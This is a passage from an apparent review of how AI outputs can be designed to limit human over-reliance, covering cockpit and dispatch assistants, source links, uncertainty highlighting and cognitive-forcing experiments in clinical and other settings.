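Experience may also matter. Pilots with under 100 hours in command were most accurate with icons (88.2%, compared with 82.4% with text). More experienced pilots did about equally well with icons (85.8%) and text (87.2%), and much worse with sound alone (72.4%). Judging by the averages, there were only four experienced pilots, too few to show which format suits such pilots better. One of them said he had hardly looked at the symbols and that icons and controllers' phrases felt "like different languages".

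No AI wrote the messages in this experiment, and everything on the screen was correct. In practice, speech recognition would probably have to turn the controller's words into icons, and it would sometimes make errors. A panel showing "cross" when the controller had said "hold short" could send an aircraft onto an occupied runway. Lyu and colleagues note that pilots already tend to hear the instruction they expect, and a wrong icon that matched it would make the mistake harder to notice. Keeping messages short does not prevent over-reliance either, since the radiologists followed wrong suggestions that gave only a single category.

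The study shows that a correct display helps pilots remember long instructions, but it found no clear difference in how steadily they flew. It doesn't show how many pilots would notice when the display is wrong.

### Speaking and staying silent

Speech is attractive in a cockpit because it leaves the eyes and hands free. But listeners have to take it in order, as readers do with prose, and they can't look back at it. At 150 words a minute, a 60-word answer takes 24 seconds to hear, longer than it takes to read. The low accuracy for long spoken messages suggests that a listener would also forget much of it. An assistant could avoid both problems by speaking only a few words, such as "fuel leak likely, left side", and leaving the details on a screen.

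Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, built a cockpit assistant that stays quiet until a pilot needs it. It connects GPT-4o to a flight simulator and to the manuals for an Airbus A320neo. The design borrows from Airbus's *dark cockpit* principle, which keeps unnecessary alerts to a minimum so that the remaining ones stand out. The assistant has three states:

- In *Armed*, the default, it monitors the aircraft's warnings in the background.
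- In *Active*, which a serious warning triggers, it displays advice for the situation.
- In *Interactive*, the pilot can ask it questions.

When advice is triggered, the software sends the model the current flight data, the warnings, the nearby airports and their weather, and the ten passages from the manuals that best match the problem. It prompts the model to be concise and splits longer answers into pages.

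Paging keeps the window small but hides everything after the first page. A pilot on final approach might act on page one and never see a warning on page two. The first page therefore has to be safe to act on alone, like the opening line of a structured summary.

Three professional pilots tried the assistant in two simulated emergencies. In one, fuel was running low in one wing, and the assistant suggested a leak and ranked the airports where the pilot could land. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed just before landing in poor weather. The assistant advised the pilot to continue the landing because more systems might fail if the flight went on longer. All three valued the advice on where to land and wanted to talk to the assistant instead of typing.

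Pilots who followed the advice resolved the emergencies faster than those who did not. Schlichting and colleagues rightly say that this is not necessarily a sign of success. Pilots who follow advice without checking it will be fast whether or not it is right. The trial shows that the system works and that pilots can see a use for it. But it had only three pilots and no comparison flights without the assistant, so it provides no evidence that pilots would fly more safely with it.

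### Changing the form to suit the pilot's workload

A system that is quiet by default is designed on the assumption that pilots need more information when something goes wrong, but that may also be when they are least able to take it in. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to measure how much a pilot can take in and adjust its guidance to match.

Sensors under a virtual-reality headset shine near-infrared light into the pilot's forehead and record how much of it the tissue absorbs, which indicates changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Software uses the readings to classify the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or in the best range. A small Microsoft LLM then chooses the form and amount of guidance, following rules that the researchers refined with experienced pilots:

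| Pilot's state | Form of guidance | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | Mainly visual, such as a ghostly hand pointing at the next control | Essential commands only |
| Best range | Visual and spoken | Commands and some context |
| Underloaded | Visual and text, often with speech | Full details |

The rules drop text first when a pilot is under strain. They are also based on the assumption that a bored pilot may miss things and that more information will help, but adding details to a routine task could equally teach the pilot to ignore them.

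In a simulated cockpit, eight licensed pilots tested the system on part of the preflight checklist for a Black Hawk helicopter. Each completed nine procedures three times, once with a paper checklist, once with guidance in randomly chosen forms, and once with the adaptive guidance. The system sounded an alert for errors in all three conditions.

The results were mixed:

- **Working memory:** the odds that a reading was in the best range were about twice as high with adaptive guidance as with the checklist, and about four times as high as with random guidance.
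- **Attention:** there was no clear difference.
- **Perception:** both kinds of guidance did better than the checklist, but random guidance did best.
- **Time:** the abstract reports faster completion with adaptive guidance, but the differences could easily be due to chance.
- **Errors:** pilots made about 55% more errors with adaptive guidance than with the paper checklist.

The error count matters most among these results, because a pilot whose brain readings look ideal can still leave a switch in the wrong position. Wen and colleagues suspect that the guidance made pilots complacent, while the paper checklist forced them to concentrate. Errors were about as common with random guidance as with adaptive guidance, so if the suspicion is right, the problem was having prompts at all, whatever their form.

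The experiment was small, and technical faults made some of the brain readings from two pilots unusable. The LLM also confused problems of attention with problems of perception, so it may have chosen unsuitable guidance for both. A better model might choose better guidance. The pilots liked the adaptive system and said it gave them the right amount of information at the right time. As with the chatbot in the simulated factory, the option that felt easier did not improve performance.

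Two experienced Black Hawk pilots who tried the system thought it would suit trainees, who are still learning where the controls are, but not routine flights by experts. Participants also wanted to keep the paper checklist in case the system failed.

### What an interrupted dispatcher could use

Emergency dispatchers, unlike pilots, have to find the few calls that need them in a long and changing list. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) observed this work at a control centre in Wales to find out where AI might help, but they did not test any AI.

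The Welsh ambulance service receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day. Two people, a critical care clinician and an allocator, monitor all of them and send specialist teams by helicopter or car to an average of 15 incidents a day. Each has at least four screens, a tablet, a telephone and a radio. During 17 hours of detailed observation, they spoke to each other or someone else about once every two minutes.

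Their list holds about 100 calls at quiet times and up to 250 when busy, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen. Calls move as new information arrives. According to the researchers, keeping one's place becomes noticeably harder once the list has more than 15 or 20 items, and with over 50, looking away and back becomes a serious interruption.

The staff first decide whether to open a call and read its details. If it looks serious, they decide whether to find out more, usually by listening to the call or contacting someone at the scene. They then decide whether to send a team. They open over half of all calls but seek more information on fewer than 2%.

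Wilson and colleagues conclude that the first decision is the most promising place for unobtrusive help. At that point, staff have many calls and only a line of text about each, so a hint about where to look could save time. People who know more about the case would still make the later decisions. A wrong hint could draw attention away from another call, but it would not send a helicopter to the wrong place.

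In a previous attempt at this, the software let emergency call handlers flag calls that might need a specialist team. They flagged many calls that didn't need one and missed many that did, and the service eventually removed the feature.

Flagging calls accurately is hard. Suppose 15 of 2,000 daily calls need a team, and an AI system flags 90% of those and only 5% of the rest. It would produce about 113 flags, of which about 99 would be wrong, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. Staff therefore have to be able to check each flag in a few seconds at most, or they will soon stop looking at the flags.

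These observations suggest that a useful flag would be quick to reach, easy to review and unobtrusive. It should appear in the list itself, not on a fifth screen. A few words of explanation next to the symbol, such as "trapped under horse", would let staff judge the flag without opening the call. The flag should probably be a mark beside the call, because moving urgent calls to the top would make people lose their place.

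A spoken alert would suit this ambulance control room badly. The staff already listen to callers, crews and each other, sometimes all at once. The researchers saw them use hand signals or point at information to avoid interrupting a colleague on a call. Staff also volunteered information, often just when a colleague needed it. Software that can't detect when someone is talking to an ambulance crew should not give spoken alerts.

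### What graphics leave out

Some instructions are hard to draw. Five pilots rated how well the air traffic icons conveyed their meaning, on a scale up to 5. "Land", "climb" and "turn left" had a median of 5, but "when able", which tells the pilot to act once it is possible, scored lowest, at 3. A condition is harder to draw than an action because it has no shape or direction. A pilot who recognised the icon for the action but overlooked the one for the condition could carry out the right instruction too early.

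A symbol or colour also puts a case in a category, which can be wrong or too broad. The Welsh dispatch system gives each call a code and a coloured priority based on the caller's answers to set questions. If someone falls and a heavy object or animal lands on them, the call may be coded as a fall. The next questions are then about the fall, and the code may record a minor one even though the real danger is a crushing injury. In the list, only the line of free text beside the code might reveal this danger.

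Graphics and icons can also leave out the reasons for a recommendation. In the simulated hydraulic failure, an arrow pointing to the runway could have directed the pilot to continue the landing, but it could not have conveyed that a longer flight risked more failures. A pilot who knew that the remaining systems were sound would then have had no reasoning to challenge.

Graphics can also look more certain than the information behind them. A green symbol for a valve looks the same whether the last reading came a second ago or an hour ago, unless the designer shows the reading's age. A graph also leaves out facts. If it covers only the past hour, a leak that has developed slowly since yesterday may look like a flat line.

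Prose works better when the reader needs an explanation, when an instruction depends on a condition, or when a situation is too unusual to have a symbol. It also suits readers who were not present and have time to follow what happened, such as investigators or the next day's team. Lyu and colleagues suggest using icons for routine instructions and text for complex or exceptional ones, though they have not tested how well pilots would switch between the two. In a control room, a graph could show the temperatures of all six pumps, with one sentence below it: "Pump 3 cooling valve closed at 13:40 for maintenance, reopening not recorded."

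## Links to sources and marks of uncertainty

An operator who reads in AI-generated text that someone closed a cooling valve at 13:40 can check this in the valve log. If one click opens the log at the right entry, the check takes a few seconds. If the operator has to log in to another system and scroll through the day's events, they will probably trust the sentence without checking it. Links to sources can reduce the time and effort needed to check an AI statement, and marks of uncertainty can show readers which statements most need checking.

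### When checking is worth the effort

A simple rule describes when a check is worthwhile:

Cost of the check < chance the statement is wrong × chance the check reveals the error × harm if the error stands

Suppose a clinician expects one statement in 100 to be wrong, a check would catch nine errors in ten, and a missed error in a routine letter would take 20 minutes to fix. Each check then saves about 11 seconds on average (0.01 × 0.9 × 1,200 seconds). The clinician might open a linked passage that takes five seconds to read, but would not search the chart for two minutes. If the error could kill the patient, even a long search would be worthwhile.

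If the software became ten times more accurate, the same check would be worth spending only about one second on. More accurate software can therefore lead people to check less, even when the links stay the same.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that over-reliance is partly a choice between the effort of checking and the ease of agreeing. They suggested that explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because reading an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. An explanation should help only if it makes checking easier. Nobody calculates this trade-off at the bedside, but people do seem to respond to effort and reward.

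One study with 731 people used mazes to test whether an AI system's explanations help people reject its wrong answers. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system suggested one. Its accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a line showing the system's path, which crossed a wall when the answer was wrong. The line made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest ones, where following a line is much easier than finding a path, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers.

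People accepted more wrong answers when they read the path in words ("left, up, right") than when they saw it as a line, and about as many as when they had no explanation. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

In one version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But the software needed the locations of the walls to do this. If an LLM could find its own mistakes that reliably, readers would not need to look for them. A reader can also check a route using only the maze, but checking a sentence about a patient requires information from outside the sentence. An LLM's prose explanation is probably more like the directions in words than like the line.

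### Following a link from a claim to its source

The Duke institute that built the intensive care handover summaries also runs Scout, a tool that answers questions about a patient's record. Each claim in an answer has a citation, and selecting the citation opens an "evidence card" with the note or test result behind the claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks in 11 months.

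In an earlier randomised trial, Scout cut task time by 37.6%, and a manual review of 187 claims found no invented content, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. In routine use, the median answer took 40 seconds and the slowest tenth took more than two and a half minutes, so the tool suits a planned review better than a resuscitation. None of these figures measures how often users opened the evidence cards.

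Suppose a similar tool summarizes the record of Mr Reed, the breathless man who had stopped his blood thinner. It writes "Stopped apixaban on 3 March, restarted it on 7 March" and gives a link for each date. The physician opens the first link and finds a nurse's note that supports the claim, "Last dose of apixaban 3 March." The second link opens the colonoscopy report, which reads "Restart apixaban on 7 March if no bleeding."

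The second passage is real, and it mentions the right drug and the right date. But it is an instruction, so it does not show that Mr Reed took the drug. A physician who notices this will ask him whether he did, but one who doesn't may underestimate the chance of a clot in his lungs.

Links can fail in other ways too:

| Failure | In Mr Reed's summary | What could alert the physician |
|---|---|---|
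| A real passage does not support the claim | "Restarted it on 7 March" links to an instruction | Reading the passage closely |
| Nobody opens the link | The physician sees two links and assumes both claims are sound | Nothing on the screen |
| The summary leaves out a fact | His reaction to contrast dye is missing, so it has no link | Nothing on the screen |

Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the record by searching for the exact words, but deciding whether the quotation supports the claim takes judgement. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) therefore scores the two separately for clinical answers. Suppose a summary makes 100 claims, 90 of them have an exact quotation, and the quotations fully support 72 of those 90, or 80%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that every quotation is genuine, although 28 of the 100 claims lack full support. People can also misjudge support,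 as some physicians did in the dermatology study.

Some references take so much work to check that they hardly make a claim easier to verify. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested LLMs on 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases. One model gave references such as "Wolfe et al., 2016", and a search for that reference in PubMed, a database of medical papers, returned over 600 results. The paper estimates that finding the right one would take two to five minutes per claim.

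Many answers mention an authority without giving any way to look it up. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 answers from real conversations with chatbots. Their software found mentions of research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the answers, and a web address in 1.33%. About a third of the answers in the first group may have been flagged wrongly, which is too few to explain the gap, but the saved conversations may also have lost some links. These were everyday conversations, so a hospital tool such as Scout may do far better.

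Showing which documents the software used may help readers catch a left-out fact. *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot for office workers with a map of all the available files that highlighted the ones it had retrieved. The 14 participants found the map useful for noticing when the chatbot had used the wrong files, but less useful for verifying the answer itself. A hospital version could show that a summary used no radiology notes, which might prompt a physician to check those notes for a reaction to contrast dye. It would not help if the software had used the right note but left out the reaction.

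### What links and explanations did to reliance

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* describes an experiment that separated the effect of links from that of explanations. In it, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw an AI answer to each question, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real and mostly accurate web pages, some with both, and some with neither.

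| Shown with the AI answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links without explanations raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. When participants also saw an explanation, most of that 10-point reduction disappeared.

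Links worked this well even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants opened at least one link in 25.8% of the cases that offered any. In an earlier part of the research, 16 people thought aloud while a researcher watched, and they checked sources in 63.8% of cases. Hospitals that test links under observation may therefore overestimate how often staff will open them.

When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer more often than those who had links but opened none (37.0% versus 24.2%), but most of their answers were still wrong. Participants chose whether to open links, so opening them may not explain the whole difference.

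When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links also raised participants' average confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Several said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. A link can therefore make an unchecked claim more credible even if the reader never opens it.

Visible contradictions reduced over-reliance by slightly more than links did. One AI answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself, and in 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions were unplanned and occurred in explanations for only three of the 12 questions, so differences between the questions may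 account for part of the gap.

Software could highlight contradictions within a summary, which would take the reader very little effort. But this would not catch "restarted it on 7 March", because nothing else in Mr Reed's summary contradicts it.

### A document, selected passages or an explanation

Designers must also decide what readers see after opening a link. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three options with 162 members of the US public. Participants judged whether 15 AI answers about science news articles were correct, and on average 30% were not. One group could consult the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. The third saw an LLM's explanation, and the researchers told this group that a different AI would check the answer.

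| Measure | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accepted the AI answer | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows follow from the acceptance and accuracy figures, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. A reader who made no mistakes would then have accepted 70%. The group with passages accepted slightly fewer than that, which is under-reliance, and the group with explanations accepted far more.

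Overall accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups, because people with explanations accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for most of the wrong answers they missed. This hides the danger, since rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one are rarely equally serious in a hospital. Accepting a false "no allergies" entry could kill a patient, whereas rejecting a correct allergy entry wastes a minute.

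The explanations may have been unusually misleading because the researchers had instructed the LLM to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although its responses sometimes included objections. Explanations that presented both sides might do less harm, as they did in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. Participants did not trust the explanations more than the passages or the article, but they trusted the AI system that had produced the answers more when they saw explanations (5.4 out of 7) than when they saw the full article (4.1).

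Passages worked less well for complicated answers. When an answer was a list or a summary, the evidence for it could be spread across the article, and three paragraphs might not contain it all. People who see only part of the evidence may reject a correct answer because they can't confirm it. The same problem would affect a claim such as "no history of stroke", because no single passage can establish it.

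Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had not opened the supporting material. When each of the five answers had its own material, they also excluded articles for which participants had opened it for fewer than four. Their results therefore show how well people check after opening the material, but the low click rate in the previous experiment suggests that most people won't open it. Placing the supporting passage directly beneath the claim could remove the need to click. That would lengthen the summary, so it makes most sense for the few claims that could change treatment.

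Features that help users find errors can also make software less popular. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), search results helped people detect errors in an LLM's answers, but seeing those errors lowered their opinion of the system. A vendor that chose features by user satisfaction might therefore remove the search results.

### What a mark of uncertainty measures

A link lowers the cost of checking a claim, and a mark of uncertainty suggests which claims to check first. The mark may be a word such as "probably", a number such as 80%, or a highlight over a phrase. Software produces a highlight by giving each phrase a score and colouring those that cross a threshold. The score itself can come from several places:

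| Basis of the mark | How the software obtains it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM's own wording | The LLM writes "probably" as part of its answer | The wording may not match any measured confidence |
| Word probabilities | The LLM assigns a probability to each word as it writes | The result depends on the phrasing |
| Repeated answers | The LLM answers several times and the software compares the results | The LLM may repeat the same mistake |
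| Support in the source | A second model compares each claim with the record | The record or the second model may be wrong |

The probability an LLM assigns to a word differs from the probability that the claim is true, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is completing a sentence which says that Mr Reed is no longer taking apixaban, and it assigns 40% to "stopped", 35% to "discontinued" and 25% to "ceased". "Stopped" looks doubtful at 40%, but all three words mean the same thing here, and their probabilities add up to 100%.

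A display based on the raw probability of a sentence would also mark long sentences as doubtful simply because they are long. If the model gives each word a probability of 95%, a 20-word sentence has a probability of only 36% (0.95^20), while a five-word sentence has a probability of 77%.

Comparing repeated answers avoids some of this. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) measures disagreement between sampled answers with entropy:

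H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers that give each version. If the LLM is asked ten times for the date of Mr Reed's last dose and always answers 3 March, the entropy is 0. If half the answers are 3 March and half are 5 March, the entropy is 1. The method also highlighted correct text, because the sampled answers varied for reasons unrelated to errors.

The opposite failure is more dangerous. If the LLM confuses the last dose with the colonoscopy, it may answer 5 March all ten times, and the entropy, which measures how much the answers vary, is again 0. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes this as a weakness of consistency-based uncertainty scores, which are lowest for errors that a model repeats confidently.

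Comparing the claim with the record would catch that mistake, but not a mistake in the record itself. If the nurse had typed the wrong date, a faithful summary would repeat it and still be rated as fully supported.

A reader who sees "90%" beside a sentence can't tell whether nine answers in ten agreed or a second model rated the claim as well supported. A label such as "matches the nurse's note of 5 March" would be more useful. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that even when a number is informative, readers need to see it or have the wording convey it. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, the relative likelihood that users asked for evidence or confirmation rather than accepting an answer was about 10% higher when the answer expressed uncertainty. That difference is small, and the data can't show that the wording caused it.

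### Testing highlighted text

Highlights that link an answer to its source can make the answer faster to check. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked LLM answers to arithmetic and reading questions faster when highlights marked the facts that the answer had taken from the question.

Other highlights warn of possible errors. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), Kamei, Sakata and colleagues tested such highlights with 12 people in Japan. Participants read AI answers about an invented company, then answered multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were in the company's documents. They could open the documents at any time but had only five minutes for each AI answer. Many of the AI answers contained a planted contradiction, an unsupported statement or both.

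| Display | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspected errors | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradictions and unsupported statements | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and written reasons | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting clearly did better than plain text, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Participants ranked the version with written reasons as the most useful, although their answers were no more accurate with it than with colours alone. They also opened the documents less often when they had the reasons, 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12. That difference is uncertain, but one possible explanation is that some people read the reason instead of the source.

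The highlights in this experiment were unusually accurate. The software marked all 104 sentences with planted errors and wrongly marked only 19 of 501 sound ones. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately gave wrong labels to half of a new set of answers. Participants were right 78.6% of the time with wrong labels and 90.0% with correct ones. The result with wrong labels is close to the result without highlights, so wrong labels may have cancelled the benefit without making people worse than if they had no help. The two halves contained different questions, and everyone did this test last, when they may have been tired.

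In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), an LLM instructed to find errors marked at least part of 7,542 of 10,066 labelled errors, or 74.9%. Detectors usually miss more than this. A later analysis, also by an LLM, attributed 64% of this detector's misses to mistakes by the human labellers. If that is right and the other labels were correct, the detector found about 89% of the real errors. Those it missed included overgeneralisations and unsupported details. Its highlights also often began or ended in the wrong place, so they could cover a harmless phrase next to the faulty one.

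### Marking unsupported and missing facts in medical summaries

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that marks two kinds of error in medical summaries. Red flags mark summary sentences that the record may not support, and blue flags mark sentences in the record that seem important but are missing from the summary. The blue flags provide a place to link from for omitted facts, which have no sentence in the summary to carry a link.

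To decide on a red flag, a second LLM rates each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 average 0.7. The system flags sentences at or below a threshold, which the researchers set using documents with known errors. They chose the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfied:

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × miss rate + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

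Here n is the number of documents, and the miss rate is the share in which the system left at least one unsupported sentence unflagged. With 100 documents and a target of 15%, at most 14 may contain a miss. The extra terms allow for the limited number of documents.

In tests on five kinds of text, the system flagged 8–24% of summary sentences and caught 83–95% of the unsupported ones. The target is that, on average, no more than 15% of summaries contain an unsupported sentence with no flag, and it applies only to documents like those used to set the threshold. A summary without red flags may therefore still contain invented content.

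Facts missing from the summary were harder to mark efficiently. For short consultations, the system flagged 29% of the sentences in the transcript. For long hospital records, it flagged 66%, an average of 236 sentences per patient, so a physician who has to review them all gains little from the summary.

Three clinicians then reviewed 75 summaries, 37 of them with flags. Without flags, they found 50.4% of omissions, as mentioned earlier. With flags, the clinician or the software identified 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. But the 79.0% includes every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. Clinicians themselves highlighted only 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance.

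However, the flags didn't appear to lead to more corrections. Clinicians edited unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not those sentences had a red flag, and an automated check found that editing removed about as many omissions without the flags as with them. With only three clinicians, the study can't rule out a benefit.

### Errors without a mark

Readers may assume that unmarked text is safe. *SpanUQ* warns that someone reading a partly highlighted answer may reasonably infer that the software has checked the rest. Neither highlighting study properly tested this. The detector used by Kamei and colleagues marked every planted error, and Bedi and colleagues saw no clear difference in how often clinicians edited marked and unmarked errors. The closest evidence comes from the breast-screening readers, who caught far fewer cancers when the AI had failed to prompt them.

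The overall effect depends on how many errors the software marks. Suppose readers catch 50% of errors in plain text. With highlights, they catch 90% of the marked errors but only 20% of the unmarked ones:

| Share of errors the software marks | Errors readers catch, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 50 |
| 85% | 79.5 |
| 40% | 48 |

With the better detector, readers catch many more errors overall, but most of the errors they miss are unmarked. With the weaker one, they do slightly worse than with plain text. A hospital could measure these rates by planting errors in its own summaries and leaving some unmarked. None of these studies took place in a control room or a cockpit.

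## Deciding first, forced pauses and other checks on acceptance

Links and highlights help only readers who stop to use them, and most participants in the experiment on links never opened one. *Cognitive forcing* is a design that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where it includes checklists, short "time-outs" before a diagnosis and prompts to rule out an alternative. Four forms could suit AI text:

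| Design | What the person does | Step of over-reliance it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Records a judgement, then sees the advice | The advice becomes an anchor before the person has a view |
| Advice on request | Works without the advice unless they ask for it | The advice becomes the starting point even when the person doesn't need it |
| Delay | Waits for the advice to appear | The person accepts an answer before thinking about the case |
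| Confirm named items | Checks items such as allergies and doses before signing | The person signs a draft without reading its most dangerous parts |

A physician in a hurry can bypass all of these checks by typing anything as a first answer, requesting the advice every time, or answering a message during the delay. Ticking a box beside "allergies checked" takes no more thought than signing. If the physician had to type in the dose from the medication record, it would be harder to continue without looking at the record.

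Researchers have tested having people decide before seeing AI advice, request the advice, or wait for it. The evidence for having people confirm named items is less direct. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* mentions a checklist that improved medical students' diagnoses in written cases, but the students were not checking AI drafts.

### The first test with AI advice

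In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) took cognitive forcing from medicine and applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 US adults photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI system picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

The paper compares six designs, and each participant used one or two of them. One design had no AI, and two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well they chose the ingredient to remove:

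| Measure | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter. But when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ clearly from one another.

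Forcing did not improve overall accuracy on the meals. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 67% with forcing. Some people probably rejected good advice, as the British general practitioners did in Goddard's experiment. A hospital that measured only how often staff followed wrong advice would not detect how often they rejected correct advice.

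People also handled wrong advice best in the designs they liked and trusted least. The average difference in liking was small (3.62 out of 5 for forcing and 3.78 for immediate advice) and could be due to chance, but participants clearly found the forcing designs more complex.

The benefit was greatest for people who said they enjoy demanding thought. Their over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%, while the fall for everyone else, from 50% to 37%, could be due to chance. But only the group that enjoys demanding thought clearly liked forcing less than immediate advice. If a hospital made the forcing step optional, the staff it helped most might be the first to switch it off.

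### When the wrong advice is a piece of text

Choosing an ingredient is simpler than editing a draft, because the person only has to keep or drop the AI's answer. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested forcing in a writing task. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions about staff policies, such as maternity leave. For each question, participants had an AI-drafted reply and the relevant policy document, which averaged 555 words. Four of the eight replies contained unsupported additions.

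Each participant had one kind of forcing step in half of their tasks. Some wrote their own answer before seeing the AI's. Others had to read the document first, and the rest saw colours showing which parts of the document resembled the AI's answer.

The unsupported additions made the final answers worse. The forcing steps improved answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from those additions. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

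Deciding first did not always keep AI errors out of the final answer. Some participants wrote a correct answer, saw a wrong AI reply and added it to their own, even when the two conflicted. Suppose a physician writes that Mr Reed, the breathless patient with a previous clot, stopped apixaban on 3 March and may not have restarted it. The AI draft says he restarted it on 7 March. If the physician pastes that sentence below their own, the note contradicts itself, and the next reader may believe the wrong sentence.

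Ashktorab and colleagues also found that people in the write-first group used more of the AI's text in tasks that did not require them to write first. They suggest that participants were compensating for the earlier effort. If clinicians do the same, a demanding check on one draft could make them less careful with the next.

### AI as a first or second opinion

Software could also compare the person's answer with the AI's and point out where they disagree. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to do this. In the trial, 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour.

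In the first-opinion group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. In the second-opinion group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could then revise their answers. The AI could also produce a table showing who had suggested each diagnosis, with comments for and against. Physicians who did not know the source of each answer scored the possible diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

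| Measure | No AI | AI as second opinion | AI as first opinion | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Average time per case | – | 688 seconds | 631 seconds | – |

The 90% for the AI alone in the paper's abstract appears to be the median of 89.5%, rounded up. The no-AI figure comes from the second-opinion group's initial answers, so part of that group's gain may be due to a second look at the case.

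The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, with a 95% interval from about 2 points in favour of AI second to 8 in favour of AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, which was probably not due to chance. It was also 57 seconds faster per case, but that difference is uncertain. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the time difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. All six came from the AI-second group, so excluding them could have biased the comparison.

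Neither group did better than the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found across several studies that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI by itself.

The trial did not measure how well either order protects against bad advice, although its results seem to favour showing the advice first. The AI's advice contained no planted errors and was usually right, so physicians had more to gain than to lose by relying on it early. A trial with deliberately faulty advice, like the one in Pakistan, could show whether deciding first reduces the harm. Deciding first is unlikely to remove the harm completely, since scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after physicians in the second-opinion group saw the AI's answer, though they rose in 52.

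The second-opinion design also had a flaw that software could fix. When the LLM in this trial answered second, the clinician's answers influenced it despite instructions to disregard them. It often repeated the clinician's diagnoses, as mentioned earlier, and it included all of the clinician's proposed next steps in 52% of sampled cases, compared with 24% when it answered first. A better system would run the model on the case alone, hold back its answer until the physician had responded, and then compare the two.

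Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians always record their own judgement before seeing the model's answer. If the two disagree, the hospital would send the case to an independent second clinician. They have not tested this arrangement, and it would be practical only where a second clinician is available in time.

### Teaching people to stop and think

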